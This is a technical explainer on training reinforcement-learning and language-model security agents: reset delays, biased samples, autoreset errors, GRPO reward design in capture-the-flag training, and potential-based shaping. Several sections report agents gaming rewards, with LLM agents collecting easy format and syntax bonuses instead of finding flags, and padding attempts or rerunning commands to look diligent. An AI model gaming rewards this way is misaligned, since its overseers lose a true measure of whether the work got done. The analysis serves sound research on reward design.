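A five-step restore in CAGE 4 takes almost no real time, because the simulator only counts the steps. On real software, actions and resets both take real time. The reset delay is the time an environment takes to return to its starting state, during which the agent can't learn from it. This delay always reduces how much experience an agent gets per hour. In some set-ups it also skews the data the agent learns from, or causes success to score lower than mediocre work.

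### Why real software is slow to reset

A simulator holds its network as values in memory, so a reset only has to overwrite them. Even loading a simulated network of 1,000 machines and 1,000 services took about 3.5 seconds, according to *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

An emulated network has to start real programs. A container, which isolates programs but shares the host's operating system, must launch them and load their data. A virtual machine must usually boot its own operating system first. The gym must then wait for the services to respond. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured environments for coding agents and found that light containers spent most of their time on set-up and the agent's actions, while more strongly isolated environments spent more on starting up and becoming ready.

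*CyGIL* (Li, Fayad and Taylor, 2021) reports some of the few measured reset times for a cyber gym. Its attackers trained on emulated networks running on a single laptop. Each reset removed what the attacker had left behind and returned its footholds to their starting positions.

| | 4-host network | 9-host network |
|---|---|---|
| One action | under 1 s on average | under 1 s to about 2 min |
| One episode | about 30 s | 20–30 min |
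| One reset | 3 s | 40 s |

Resets took about a tenth of the time on the small network and only 2–3% on the larger one, where slow actions were the main problem. But the share grows as the attacker improves. On the small network, the trained attacker needed only four actions to steal its target file. If those actions took less than 4 seconds in total, resets took at least 43% of its time.

These delays add up over a training run. In a later version of the same gym, training an attacker in the emulator took 7 to 20 days, according to *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2023). In a simulator built from the emulator's data, it took 6 to 26 minutes on average, depending on the algorithm. However, collecting enough data to build that simulator initially took about as long as training in the emulator.

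Many researchers still train in simulators for this reason, as in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026). But the resulting policy may not transfer well. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026), which trains a defender directly in an emulated network, cites earlier experiments in which success rates were as low as 66% after the move from simulation to emulation.

### Fewer samples per hour

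If an episode has n actions of a seconds each, followed by a reset of D seconds, one worker (one running copy of the environment) collects

n / (na + D) actions per second

With 1-second actions and a 40-second reset, an attacker that needs 100 actions per episode collects about 2,570 actions per hour. Once it learns to finish in four actions, it collects about 330. This drop matters less if the main reward comes at the end of an episode, because the better attacker completes about 82 episodes per hour instead of 26.

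The effect can reverse for a defender. If the episode ends when the attacker captures most of the network, a better defender has longer episodes and spends less of its time waiting for resets. In gyms with fixed-length episodes, such as CAGE 2, the defender's skill doesn't affect the share of time spent on resets.

Slow resets give the agent fewer samples per hour, whether the algorithm counts steps or seconds. Having fewer samples per hour doesn't change which policy is best, but a team with a fixed number of training hours may stop before the agent has learned to act well, and then mistakenly blame the reward for its poor performance.

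### Biased samples

Suppose a strong action takes 1 minute and crashes the target, which then needs a 9-minute reset. A mild action also takes 1 minute but needs no reset. A worker that always takes the strong action produces one transition (a record of one action and its result) every ten minutes, while one that always takes the mild action produces ten.

Slow resets bias the training data when workers with different policies or targets run at their own pace and the learner uses transitions as they arrive. They can also bias it when the learner discards actions that haven't finished by a deadline, because slow actions are more likely to be discarded. Delay alone does not bias the data from a single worker. If the worker picks each of two actions half the time, each action accounts for half its transitions, however long the resets take.

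An agent can still learn to prefer an action that is under-represented in its data, but it learns more slowly. Suppose a strong action is worth 10 points and a mild one 2. In balanced data the average is 6, so the strong action has an advantage of 4. It accounts for half the transitions, so its average push on learning is 2. If only one transition in eleven is strong, the average drops to 2.7 and the advantage rises to 7.3, but the average push falls to about 0.66.

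The preference can reverse when the targets differ. Suppose the strong action earns 10 points on a fragile target but crashes it, forcing a reset. On a robust target, the strong action earns nothing and no reset is needed. The mild action earns 2 points on either target. One worker attacks each target, choosing the two actions equally often, and the agent can't tell the targets apart. In 22 minutes, the worker on the fragile target makes only two strong attempts because of the resets, while the other worker makes eleven. These 13 attempts earn 20 points, an average of about 1.5, so the mild action looks better. With equal numbers of strong attempts on each target, the strong action would average 5 points.

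This reversal can happen to an algorithm that counts only steps. Running the workers in lockstep prevents it because every worker then contributes the same number of steps, but all must wait for the slowest. With 16 workers, 1-second actions and a 1% chance that an action triggers a 40-second reset, at least one worker needs a reset on about 15% of steps. The average step then takes nearly 7 seconds, compared with 1.4 for a worker running alone.

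### A changed objective

The strong action earns 10 points and occupies the worker for ten minutes, so it earns 1 point per minute. The mild action earns 2 points per minute. An agent trained to maximise reward per minute therefore learns to avoid crashing the target, even if the test is meant to find crashes. The strong action would earn more per minute only if the reset took less than 4 minutes.

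This effect occurs only if the objective depends on clock time. The objective can divide the reward by elapsed time, subtract a penalty for every second, including those spent on resets, or discount future rewards by the minute. If training continues after each reset and γ is 0.99 per minute, always taking the strong action is worth about 105 points and always taking the mild one is worth 200. If γ is instead applied once per action, the values are 1,000 and 200.

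An algorithm that counts steps can still learn to avoid the strong action if a crash ends the episode. At γ = 0.99, 100 mild actions in a row are worth 127 points, compared with 10 for one crash. Resetting faster wouldn't help here, because the agent loses the later rewards however long the reset takes.

Some delays belong in the objective. A penetration tester with two days to finish a job has good reason to prefer quick actions, and a real server's restart time matters to its users. But the time a laboratory takes to rebuild its test network doesn't belong in the objective, because it matters only to the people running the training.

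### WENDIGO: when success is slow

In *WENDIGO*, McFadden, Maugeri and colleagues (2024) trained a PPO agent to find requests that a web service takes a very long time to answer, so developers can fix the weakness before an attacker exploits it. They tested the agent on a deliberately vulnerable application in a container. The reward was the response time in seconds. If an action produced no new request, the environment skipped it and gave a reward of zero.

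| | No limits on requests | Limits on requests |
|---|---|---|
| Steps reported | 384 | 1,280 |
| Longest response, trained agent | 1,649.57 s, at step 350 | 208 s, at step 1,155 |
| Longest response, random choices | 70.74 s | 81.61 s |
| Longest response, general testing tool | 23.96 s | 29.68 s |

In both settings, the container ran out of memory after the agent's slowest request and had to restart. Bates and colleagues cite this work for the general point that an attacker searching web applications for weaknesses causes more downtime as it improves, and so receives less reward signal per hour. They see the same problem in a defender whose penalties become rarer as it improves.

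For WENDIGO, the slow responses may have taken more time than the restarts. The longest response took over 27 minutes and produced a single reward. The agent updated its policy every 128 steps, so if each response took 208 seconds, it would wait more than seven hours between updates. McFadden and colleagues don't report how long the restarts took.

The rewards became rarer but larger. An hour spent waiting for responses earns about 3,600 points, whether it contains two very slow responses or thousands of quick ones. Dividing the reward by elapsed time would therefore make it useless, since nearly every request would earn about 1 point per second. A request that crashed the target would earn slightly less because of the restart. PPO counted steps rather than seconds, so for this agent a 1,649-second response was worth far more than a 70-second one.

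A crash could still have reduced the agent's later rewards. In the setting without limits, the agent had taken 350 steps to reach such a slow response, and after the crash it had to start again from its initial request. The published results can't show whether this taught it to avoid crashes, because in both settings the crash came during the last batch of steps reported, before the agent had updated its policy in response.

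The skipped steps are the closest thing to idling in these results. Without limits, they made up 43% of the trained agent's steps, compared with 48% when actions were chosen at random. With limits, the figures were 37% and 39%. The agent therefore shows no sign that it learned to waste steps, although the comparison seems to use only one run per setting.

### The step that never happened

Software can also distort learning during resets that take almost no time. Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI's Gym, can run several copies of an environment side by side in a "vectorised environment". Each copy resets automatically after its episode ends, by default on the next step, according to the feature's current documentation, *Vectorize*. On that step the environment ignores the agent's action, gives a reward of zero and returns the new episode's first observation. It doesn't mark the step as the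 end of an episode.

If the training program stores this step as ordinary experience, it gives the agent false information. Suppose a defender's episode stops at the time limit with a server infected, and the agent's next action is to sleep. The record contains an infected network, a sleep action, no penalty and then a clean network, so sleeping appears to have cured the infection.

One such record per episode can do a lot of damage. Suppose an infected server loses 1 point per step, a clean network loses nothing, and the agent never restores the server. With γ = 0.99 and correct bootstrapping at the time limit, the infected state is worth −100. In a 100-step episode, one transition in 101 is false, so the agent's estimate v settles where

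v = (100/101) × (−1 + 0.99v) + (1/101) × 0

which gives v = −50. The false steps make up less than 1% of the data, but they halve the apparent harm of leaving the server infected. Restoring it for 1 point would still be the better choice here, though by a smaller margin.

The error does less damage when the episode truly ends, such as when an attacker reaches its goal. The learner's target for the last real action is then just the reward, so the corrupted value of the final state doesn't affect it. A neural network may still spread the error to similar states.

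In *Deep Dive*, a post on the website of the foundation that maintains Gymnasium, Towers (2025) advises developers to leave the inserted step out of the stored experience or to mask it by giving it no weight in the update. He also describes two alternatives. In one, the program resets each copy itself. In the other, the environment resets within the step that ends the episode, so every step is genuine. That step then returns the first observation of the new episode, and the true final observation is stored separately. A program that bootstraps from the new episode's observation will again treat an infected network as if it had suddenly become clean.

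Older versions of Gymnasium reset the environment within the same step that ended the episode. Version 1.0 changed this, so training code written for the old behaviour can pick up false steps after an upgrade. Towers warns that developers must write their code for one particular reset mode.

The default does have a speed advantage. *The Value of Autoresetting* explains that when workers run in lockstep, each one either acts or resets on a given step, so the others never have to wait for it to do both. This works well for games and physics simulators, but it saves little time when a reset takes 40 seconds and an action takes 1, because the other workers still wait 40 seconds instead of 41.

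### What helps

| Problem | Requires clock time in the objective? | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer samples per hour | No | Snapshots, spare environments, reset-free training |
| Biased samples | No | Balanced sampling |
| Changed objective | Yes | Pausing the clock |
| False steps at a reset | No | Masking |

If the designer needs to count time, the simplest correction is to stop counting during resets. In the earlier example, the strong action then earns 10 points per minute and the mild one earns 2. Time spent on the action itself should still count if the action would take as long in real use. A semi-Markov treatment would apply the discount over the 1-minute action but not the 9-minute reset. Excluding reset time corrects the objective but doesn't make training faster.

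A snapshot saves the state of a running environment so that the gym can return to it without starting everything again. *DeltaBox* (2026) reports that, in tests on coding agents, two existing systems restored whole virtual machines in 0.39 to 0.76 seconds, while rebuilding the environment and repeating the agent's earlier actions took about 14.2 seconds. Taking each snapshot delayed the agent by 0.7 to 1.3 seconds, but a gym that always starts from the same state needs only one snapshot.

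Saved states also help when an environment fails partway through an episode. In *Belayer* (2026), collecting experience took 48.7% longer on average when episodes restarted from scratch after such failures, but only 1.5% longer when they resumed from the saved state.

A restored environment may not be identical to the original. The container checkpoints in *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) preserve running programs and their memory but close existing network connections. In a cyber gym, this could cut off an attacker whose foothold depends on an open connection. The study compared observations and task results before and after restoration, but such checks can't prove that the two states are equivalent. Snapshots can also keep data they shouldn't, such as reference answers, so the system described in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) removes leftover data before saving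 a new environment.

While one environment resets, the agent can train in another. Li and colleagues were considering this for their gym in 2021. *CUA-Gym* (2026) does it for agents that operate desktop computers, using a pool of 2,000 virtual machines and returning each one to a clean snapshot before reuse. On average, more than 75% of the machines were in use, and the delay in collecting experience reportedly didn't limit training. But the paper also describes the training hardware as comparatively idle while it waited for episodes to finish, so spare machines had not removed all of the waiting.

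A team needs many spare environments when resets take much longer than episodes. To keep one worker busy with the strong action, it would need ten environments, one in use and nine resetting. A better attacker needs more spares because its episodes are shorter. *Sandman* (2026), which describes Amazon's service for running training environments, notes that starting environments in advance shortens the wait but ties up resources before anyone has asked for them.

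To balance sampling, the learner can take the same number of transitions from each target or give more weight to those from slow targets. In the two-target example, either method raises the strong action's average from 1.5 to its correct value of 5. But the learner would still have only two strong attempts on the fragile target for every eleven on the robust one, so its estimate for the fragile target would remain less certain. Balancing should correct for the delay without forcing every action to appear equally often, because PPO's update relies on data that reflect the policy's own choices.

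Some tasks can continue indefinitely, so an agent can train on them without resets. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot to walk back and forth without episodes. The robot earned a reward for moving in a set direction. When it left a circle in the middle of the arena, the direction changed to point back towards the centre, so nobody had to carry the robot back to a starting point. It learned to walk in about an hour with either of two quite different algorithms.

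A long contest between an attacker and a defender could work similarly, because the defender's restores return machines to their starting state. But a crashed service will still need a restart, and restores don't remove everything that changes over time. In McFadden and colleagues' test, the request that took 208 seconds during training averaged about 20 seconds when they later sent it repeatedly for an hour, because its response time depended on records that the target had accumulated. An agent trained without resets may learn to exploit a condition that a freshly started service wouldn't have.

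### When extra resets help

Resets can also speed up learning. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* tested agents that returned to the start at random moments during training but kept everything they had learned. On a large grid, moderate reset rates reached the best route in fewer steps than training without extra resets. The resets helped partly because they sent agents that had wandered far from the goal back to the start. Successful attempts also tended to be shorter, so information about the reward spread back to the starting point in fewer episodes.

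The benefit of resets depended on how hard the goal was to find. In the version of MountainCar with a larger valley, occasional resets helped when the agent received +1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, but very frequent resets interrupted the car before it could build enough momentum to climb out. Resets made little difference with a penalty of 1 per step. In the standard valley, where the car could find the goal without help, resets didn't help under either reward.

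On the grid, resetting at fixed intervals gave a larger maximum gain than resetting at random, but it helped over a narrower range of intervals. The best interval changes as the agent learns, and random resets are less sensitive to the choice of interval because they cover a range. In a task with a cliff, extra resets sped up learning without changing the route the agent finally learned, whereas changing the discount factor changed which route was best. The study excluded the resets from the agent's updates, which prevents the false-step error.

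All these gains are in training steps, so they assume that resets take no time. Suppose an agent resets every k steps, each step takes a seconds, and the extra resets cut the number of steps needed by a factor of S. Ignoring any resets that would have happened anyway, training finishes sooner only if the reset delay D satisfies

D < (S − 1) × k × a

If resetting every 100 one-second steps halves the number of steps needed, it saves time as long as each reset takes less than 100 seconds. A 40-second reset would shorten training, but the 9-minute one would make it take more than three times as long.

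## Do language-model agents trained on hacking tasks face the same problem?

Language-model agents can learn to pad out a failing attempt or to abandon it early. A common training method can turn a tiny bonus into a strong incentive. Most observed cases come from tasks other than hacking, but researchers have reported one clear case in security training, where agents collected easy rewards instead of working on the task.

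### How the training works

A capture-the-flag exercise is a practice target that hides a secret string called the flag. The language model writes a command, a program runs it in an isolated environment, and the model reads the output before writing its next command. The attempt ends when the model submits a flag or runs out of turns. The training program then scores the whole attempt and, depending on the score, makes the model more or less likely to write the same text again.

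A flag makes success easy to check, but an untrained model seldom finds it. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), which covers 81 papers, describes the remaining bottleneck as a shortage of useful experience, because successful attacks are rare and each attempt requires a resource-intensive reset. Designers therefore have the same reason to reward partial progress as they do with other reinforcement-learning agents.

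### Pentest-R1

In *Pentest-R1*, Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model in two stages. The first stage used 14,000 steps from more than 500 expert walkthroughs. At each step the model proposed a command and received a reward of 1.0 for matching the expert's exactly, with smaller rewards for a partial match and for correct formatting. Useless commands seldom match an expert's, so this stage gives the model little reason to issue them.

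In the second stage, the model worked on live exercises with these rewards:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Valid command | +0.05 |
| The command also runs successfully | +0.05 |
| Malformed or failed command | −0.1 |
| Attempt ends with a wrong flag | −0.2 |
| Correct flag | +1.0 |

Ten harmless commands, such as listing the same directory ten times, would earn as much as capturing the flag. But training attempts lasted only eight turns, so an agent could earn at most 0.8 this way, compared with 1.0 for the flag.

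The limit doesn't remove the incentive entirely. An agent that has the flag by its second turn earns 1.1 by submitting it at once, but 1.7 by running six more harmless commands first. An agent that finds the flag on the last turn, after five failed commands and two successful ones, earns 0.7, less than the 0.8 for running eight harmless commands and finding nothing.

These faults follow from the reward table. Kong and colleagues don't report whether their agents padded. They tested the finished model on two sets of tasks, counting a task as solved if at least one of three tries succeeded:

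| Training | AutoPenBench (33 tasks) | Cybench (40 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 7.5% |
| First stage only | 9.1% | 12.5% |
| Second stage only | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| Both stages | 24.2% | 15.0% |

The gains are small in absolute terms. On AutoPenBench, for example, the model went from solving one task to solving eight. The comparison removes whole stages rather than individual rewards, so it can't show whether the command bonus helped or hurt.

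The trained model used 31% less text than the untrained one on Cybench, which is weak evidence against heavy padding. Reasoning made up over 81% of that text, though, so the model could have reasoned less while running more commands.

### Comparing attempts at the same task

Kong and colleagues trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that doesn't need a separate estimate of each state's value. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the training program compares them with one another. If attempt i earns a total reward of Rᵢ, its advantage is

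Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the group's rewards are. In Pentest-R1's second stage, every command in an attempt receives the same advantage, whether or not it was useful.

Suppose four attempts at a task all fail, after 5, 10, 15 and 20 valid commands. The table compares a bonus of 0.1 per command with a penalty of 0.1 per turn:

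| Commands before failing | Reward with bonus | Advantage | Reward with turn penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | −1.34 | −0.5 | +1.34 |
| 10 | 1.0 | −0.45 | −1.0 | +0.45 |
| 15 | 1.5 | +0.45 | −1.5 | −0.45 |
| 20 | 2.0 | +1.34 | −2.0 | −1.34 |

Training reinforces the longest failure under the bonus, which teaches the agent to pad its attempts, and the shortest failure under the turn penalty, which teaches it to give up. Pentest-R1's eight-turn limit rules out attempts this long, but failures after 2, 4, 6 and 8 commands would have exactly the same advantages.

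Reinforcing the longest failure isn't always harmful. Early in training, that attempt may have explored the most, and a model that can't yet write valid commands has to learn to do so. But the reward is the same whether the model explores or repeats itself.

If every failed attempt runs to the turn limit, the bonus favours the attempt with the fewest errors, so the agent learns to prefer safe commands. The turn penalty is then the same for every attempt and has no effect, which makes the task one of the "zero-variance prompts" described in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026).

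When one attempt in a group succeeds, it usually gets a much higher advantage than the failures. If three attempts fail with rewards of 0.8 each and the fourth finds the flag and receives 1.7, the success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. But groups without a success are common on hard tasks. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time fails all four attempts about 66% of the time, and one that succeeds 3% of the time fails all four about 89% of the time.

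GRPO's original form penalizes long failures less per word, even without a bonus. It averages each attempt's update over the length of its text, so if two failures both have an advantage of −1 and one is ten times as long, each word of the longer one is discouraged only a tenth as strongly. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this as longer wrong answers diluting their penalty. A variant called Dr. GRPO corrects the length calculation and stops dividing by the standard deviation.

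### Why a smaller bonus may not help

An obvious response is to shrink the bonus until it hardly matters beside the flag. Dividing by the standard deviation defeats this in groups where every attempt fails. Let sᵢ be the number of valid commands in attempt i and λ the bonus for each. If nothing else differs between the attempts, then

Aᵢ = (λsᵢ − λ × mean of s) / (λ × standard deviation of s)

and λ cancels. A bonus of 0.001 per command produces the same advantages as a bonus of 0.1. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the same cancellation for groups of answers that all agree, and notes that it generally fails when the main reward also varies within the group.

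In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) observed the effect in language-model agents trained on simulated household tasks. The agents earned 10 points for success and a small bonus when their predictions of what they would see next improved. The bonus could change an episode's total by at most 0.1 points, but the agents that kept receiving it ended up predicting almost perfectly and completing almost no tasks. The title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that dislikes surprises wouldn't stay in a dark room.

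Success still fell to 1% or less with the bonus cut to a tenth of its size. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the agents did as well as those trained without the bonus. Skipping groups in which every attempt failed helped only partly, leaving success 9.9 percentage points lower.

Wang's preprint is the work of one independent researcher, and it studied a prediction bonus rather than a command bonus. Amplification also isn't always harmful. Wang's ordinary agents received a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions, which the same division amplified, but they never collapsed. Wang argues that a small reward is dangerous if it keeps varying between attempts while the main reward doesn't.

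By that reasoning, Pentest-R1's bonus should have much less effect once the model can reliably run eight valid commands, because every failure would then earn 0.8. The incentive to delay submitting a known flag would last longer, because successful attempts would still earn different amounts.

Removing the division can also cause problems. *GDPO* (2026) tested this on models learning to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. Without the division, average accuracy was 29.3%, compared with 30.2% for standard GRPO, but the share of correctly formatted answers fell from 76% to zero. Scaling each reward separately gave 32.8% accuracy and 81% correct formatting. This would work less well for a command bonus, because dividing the bonus by its own spread again makes its original size irrelevant.

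### What happened in security training

The clearest observed case is from Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025), *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*. They trained a model with GRPO on generated code-breaking puzzles, giving 1.0 for the correct flag, 0.5 for code that ran without error, 0.2 for a valid tool call and 0.1 for a correctly formatted answer. If each reward was given only once, which is consistent with the reported averages, an attempt could earn 0.8 without solving the puzzle.

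In initial experiments with harder puzzles, the models learned to collect the format and syntax rewards and stopped pursuing the flag. Running code that works but doesn't help solve the puzzle is a form of idling. Muzsai and colleagues mention this only briefly and give no figures for how often it happened.

They responded by training only on easy puzzles and by penalising agents that invented a tool's output or guessed a flag before doing any work. The rewards that were easier to earn still improved first. The share of attempts with working code rose from 39% to 56%, mostly in the first 30 training steps, and correct formatting roughly doubled within 50 steps. The solution rate rose more gradually, from 10% to 30% over about 250 steps.

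Easier puzzles also make it less likely that every attempt in a group fails. With eight attempts per group and puzzles of equal difficulty, all eight would fail 43% of the time at a 10% success rate, but 6% of the time at 30%. Muzsai and colleagues didn't test the easier puzzles and the new penalties separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* uses a reward that avoids both problems in the worked case. An agent gets 1 point for gaining administrator access and loses 1 point for failing. Bonuses for using fewer rounds or less computing time apply only to successful attempts, so a quick failure scores no better than a slow one. An invalid or missing tool call loses the agent 0.05 points, at most once per attempt.

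The training method also does not divide advantages by the standard deviation. Suppose four attempts fail and one of them includes an invalid call. With the division, that attempt would have an advantage of −1.73 and the others +0.58. Without it, the values are about −0.04 and +0.01, which better fits a minor fault. If the model replies without calling a tool, the software prompts it to continue, so the model can't stall by just writing text.

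This design doesn't prevent every shortcut, and agents can learn to rush rather than idle. In the study, the bonus for using fewer rounds hurt performance on unfamiliar machines, plausibly because agents trained with it often tried familiar methods in the first round, before they had seen any evidence that the methods would work.

The final model was trained with the computing-time bonus instead and succeeded in 112 of 120 test runs. All eight failures involved a type of weakness absent from its training. In those runs the agent kept trying ineffective actions until its rounds ran out, so it hadn't learned to give up. None of the three projects penalised failed attempts for every turn, so the part of the worked case about giving up is still only a derivation for hacking tasks.

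Another way to avoid rewarding failures is to discard them. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) trained models to imitate 486 successful attempts at 274 exercises. This keeps long failures out of the training data, but successful attempts may still contain useless commands for the model to copy.

An attempt that ends early doesn't prove that the reward is bad. Kong and colleagues found that one model they hadn't trained wrote little text on Cybench because it submitted wrong flags and ended its attempts prematurely. Researchers need to compare a model's behaviour before and after training to tell whether the reward made it stop early.

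### Padding, loops and retreat in other tasks

Researchers have observed padding most directly in mathematics. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) rewarded a model for the correct steps before its first error, and the model began splitting its reasoning into many more steps. Withholding the reward from the last part of the correct section removed the direct incentive to do this.

Rewarding a model for taking more turns can also lead it to take fewer. In *FrameThinker* (2025), a model that answers questions about long videos received such a reward. The number of turns rose at first, then collapsed after about 170 training steps in one version and 270 in another. Making the reward conditional didn't prevent the collapse.

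A model can learn to make short attempts even when extra turns aren't penalized. *SimpleTIR* (2025) attributes this to punishing a whole attempt for a mistake in its final turns. The sound early turns are penalized too, so the model learns that a single-turn answer is safer. The remedy was to exclude from training any attempt containing a turn with neither complete code nor a final answer.

Agents also get stuck when they aren't rewarded for it. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* describes a household task in which an agent picked up a mug it was supposed to cool, then repeatedly tried to go to the place where it already was. The environment returned "Nothing happens" on 31 of 50 steps. An agent trained with a small penalty for repeated observations finished the same task in eight steps.

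In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) built checks for such behaviour into the training of agents that write code and use a command line. They rewarded agents for completing stages of a task, with completion judged partly by another language model. They were concerned that an agent might rerun the same test several times to look diligent, so automatic checks flag repeated commands and commands that do nothing. The checks can only deduct points, so agents can't earn rewards by satisfying them.

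The penalty for flagged steps is weakest in failed attempts, where padding is most likely. In a successful attempt, a flag lowers a step's reward from 1.5 or 0.5 to −1. In a failed attempt, it lowers the reward only from −0.8 to −1 if the agent completed the stage, and leaves it at −1.2 if it didn't. The checks have no effect on tasks where the agent succeeds in some attempts but fewer than 75%, because training then uses only the final outcome.

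## Can a shaped reward leave the best policy unchanged?

A designer can add rewards without changing which policy is best, provided the additions take a particular form. Ng and colleagues proved this in 1999. The designer first chooses a function Φ, called the potential, that assigns a number to every state. When an action takes the agent from state s to state s′, the extra reward is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

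The designer gives a high potential to states they consider promising, so the agent gains points by moving towards them and loses points by moving away. The potential can be any function of the state. A bad one can slow learning, but the policy with the highest shaped return is still the one with the highest base return.

Ng and colleagues showed that any other kind of extra reward can make a worse policy earn the most reward, and that a designer must know more about the task to rule this out. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extended the result by identifying all the reward changes that leave the best policy unchanged in a given task.

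### Why the extra rewards cancel

Suppose an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, up to s_N. Discounted back to the start, the extra rewards are

- first step: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- second step: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- third step: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The positive term in each line cancels the negative term in the next. Only the two ends of the chain survive, which gives the formula that Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derived for episodes of finite length:

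shaped return = base return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent can't influence Φ(s₀), because s₀ comes before its first action. If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, the middle term disappears and every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the ranking of the policies stays the same. The ranking also stays the same if the episode never ends, because γᴺ shrinks towards zero.

### Letting nodes fall and cleaning them again

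Suppose the defender of a 50-node network loses a point only when every node is compromised. To encourage earlier action, the designer might add 1 point for each node the defender cleans. The defender then earns nothing for preventing an attack, but it earns a point each time it lets a node fall and cleans it on the next step, which it can do 50 times in a 100-step episode.

Now let the potential be minus the number of compromised nodes. The defender still gains a point for cleaning a node, but it already lost about as much when the node was compromised.

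| | Bonus for cleaning, γ = 1 | Potential, γ = 1 | Potential, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A node falls | 0 | −1 | −0.99 |
| The defender cleans it | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Total, discounted to the first step | +1 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, cleaning comes one step later, so its reward is discounted to 0.99, which exactly offsets the loss. The rewards over the cycle sum to zero at any discount factor.

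### A small reward for standing still

With γ below 1, the extra reward isn't zero when nothing changes. If ten nodes are compromised and stay that way, the defender receives

F = 0.99 × (−10) − (−10) = +0.1

on every step. A defender that only scans collects this reward although the network hasn't improved.

Over a complete episode, the defender gains nothing by idling. Suppose the attacker has stopped. A defender that could clean all ten nodes on the first step would get 10 extra points then and none afterwards. The idle defender gets 0.1 points on each of the first 99 steps, which come to 6.3 after discounting. On the last step the potential goes from −10 to zero, which brings another 10 points, or 3.7 after discounting. Its total is therefore also 10, because the 0.1 points per step make up for the delay in receiving the final 10.

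An agent that is still learning doesn't know these totals. Suppose it estimates the value of each action separately, as a DQN does, and all its estimates start at 0. If it scans first, its estimate for scanning rises above 0 and exceeds its estimates for all untried actions. Restoring one of the ten nodes would have earned 0.99 × (−9) + 10 = +1.09, but the agent can't learn this until it tries restoring one.

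In this example the delay is short. If the agent can scan or restore any of the 50 nodes, and acts at random on 5% of steps, it will restore a compromised node by chance about once in 100 steps. But an agent that stores its estimates in a table has to repeat the discovery in every state. PPO doesn't compare actions with untried ones in this way, but it can make a similar mistake by treating a reward of +0.1 as better than expected until its value estimates adjust.

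The small reward misleads the agent mainly when the base reward is sparse, which is also when designers most want shaping. If the defender instead lost 1 point per step for each compromised node, standing still would score −9.9 and the agent would soon try something else.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains why such effects are limited to early training. An agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose estimates start higher or lower by the amount of the potential. In the example, the unshaped agent's estimates for the ten-node state would all start at −10. Standing still leads back to the same state one step later, so its value is 0.99 × (−10) = −9.9, which again looks 0.1 better than the alternatives. Potential-based shaping therefore acts as a set of initial estimates, which experience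 eventually corrects.

A lower discount factor makes the first guesses worse. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that where the potential is negative, an agent can earn a positive extra reward even as things deteriorate. This happens when the drop in potential is smaller than

((1 − γ)/γ) × |Φ(s)|

(The paper prints the inequality the wrong way round, but the line before it gives this result.) With ten compromised nodes and γ = 0.99, the threshold is 0.1, so losing another node still brings a penalty. At γ = 0.9 the threshold is 1.1, and the defender receives 0.9 × (−11) + 10 = +0.1 for losing an eleventh node. Staying at ten would have earned it +1, so the shaping still ranks that above losing a node, but an agent that has seen only the loss may treat it as a good outcome.

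### What happens on the last step

The guarantee depends on how the episode ends. Grześ gives an example in which an agent chooses between two endings, one with a base reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other with a base reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the agent earns 100 + 10γ for entering the first and 1,000γ for entering the second, so it earns more from the ending with no base reward whenever γ is above about 0.1.

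Grześ had earlier suggested giving no extra reward on the final step. That doesn't solve the problem, because the states just before the endings could differ in potential by the same amount. Setting the potential of the final state to zero works, because the last step then cancels whatever extra reward the agent gained on the way there.

An ordinary time penalty can favour giving up because it lacks this final adjustment. As Müller and Kudenko note, adding a constant c to every reward is the same as shaping with a constant potential of c/(γ − 1), except on the final step. For a penalty of 1 point per step at γ = 0.99, the potential is 100 everywhere, and the agent loses 100 − 0.99 × 100 = 1 point on each step before the last. Proper shaping would deduct 100 points on the final step instead of 1, so quitting at once would lose 100 points, the same discounted total as waiting forever.

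Grześ applies the zero-potential rule to episodes that stop at a time limit as well. That is correct if the learner treats the limit as a true ending. It is wrong if the learner bootstraps there, as Pardo and colleagues recommend when the task really continues. A shaped agent's estimate for the state at the cut-off settles at V(s′) − Φ(s′), where V(s′) is the value under the base reward. The target for the last action should therefore keep the true potential:

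r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ(V(s′) − Φ(s′)) = r + γV(s′) − Φ(s)

If the program sets Φ(s′) to zero at the time limit but still bootstraps, the target is too high by −γΦ(s′). The defender then gets a false reward of 9.9 points for reaching the time limit with ten compromised nodes, and none for reaching it with a clean network. A team that follows both pieces of advice without adjusting either could therefore teach a defender to leave nodes compromised.

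### Shifting the potential

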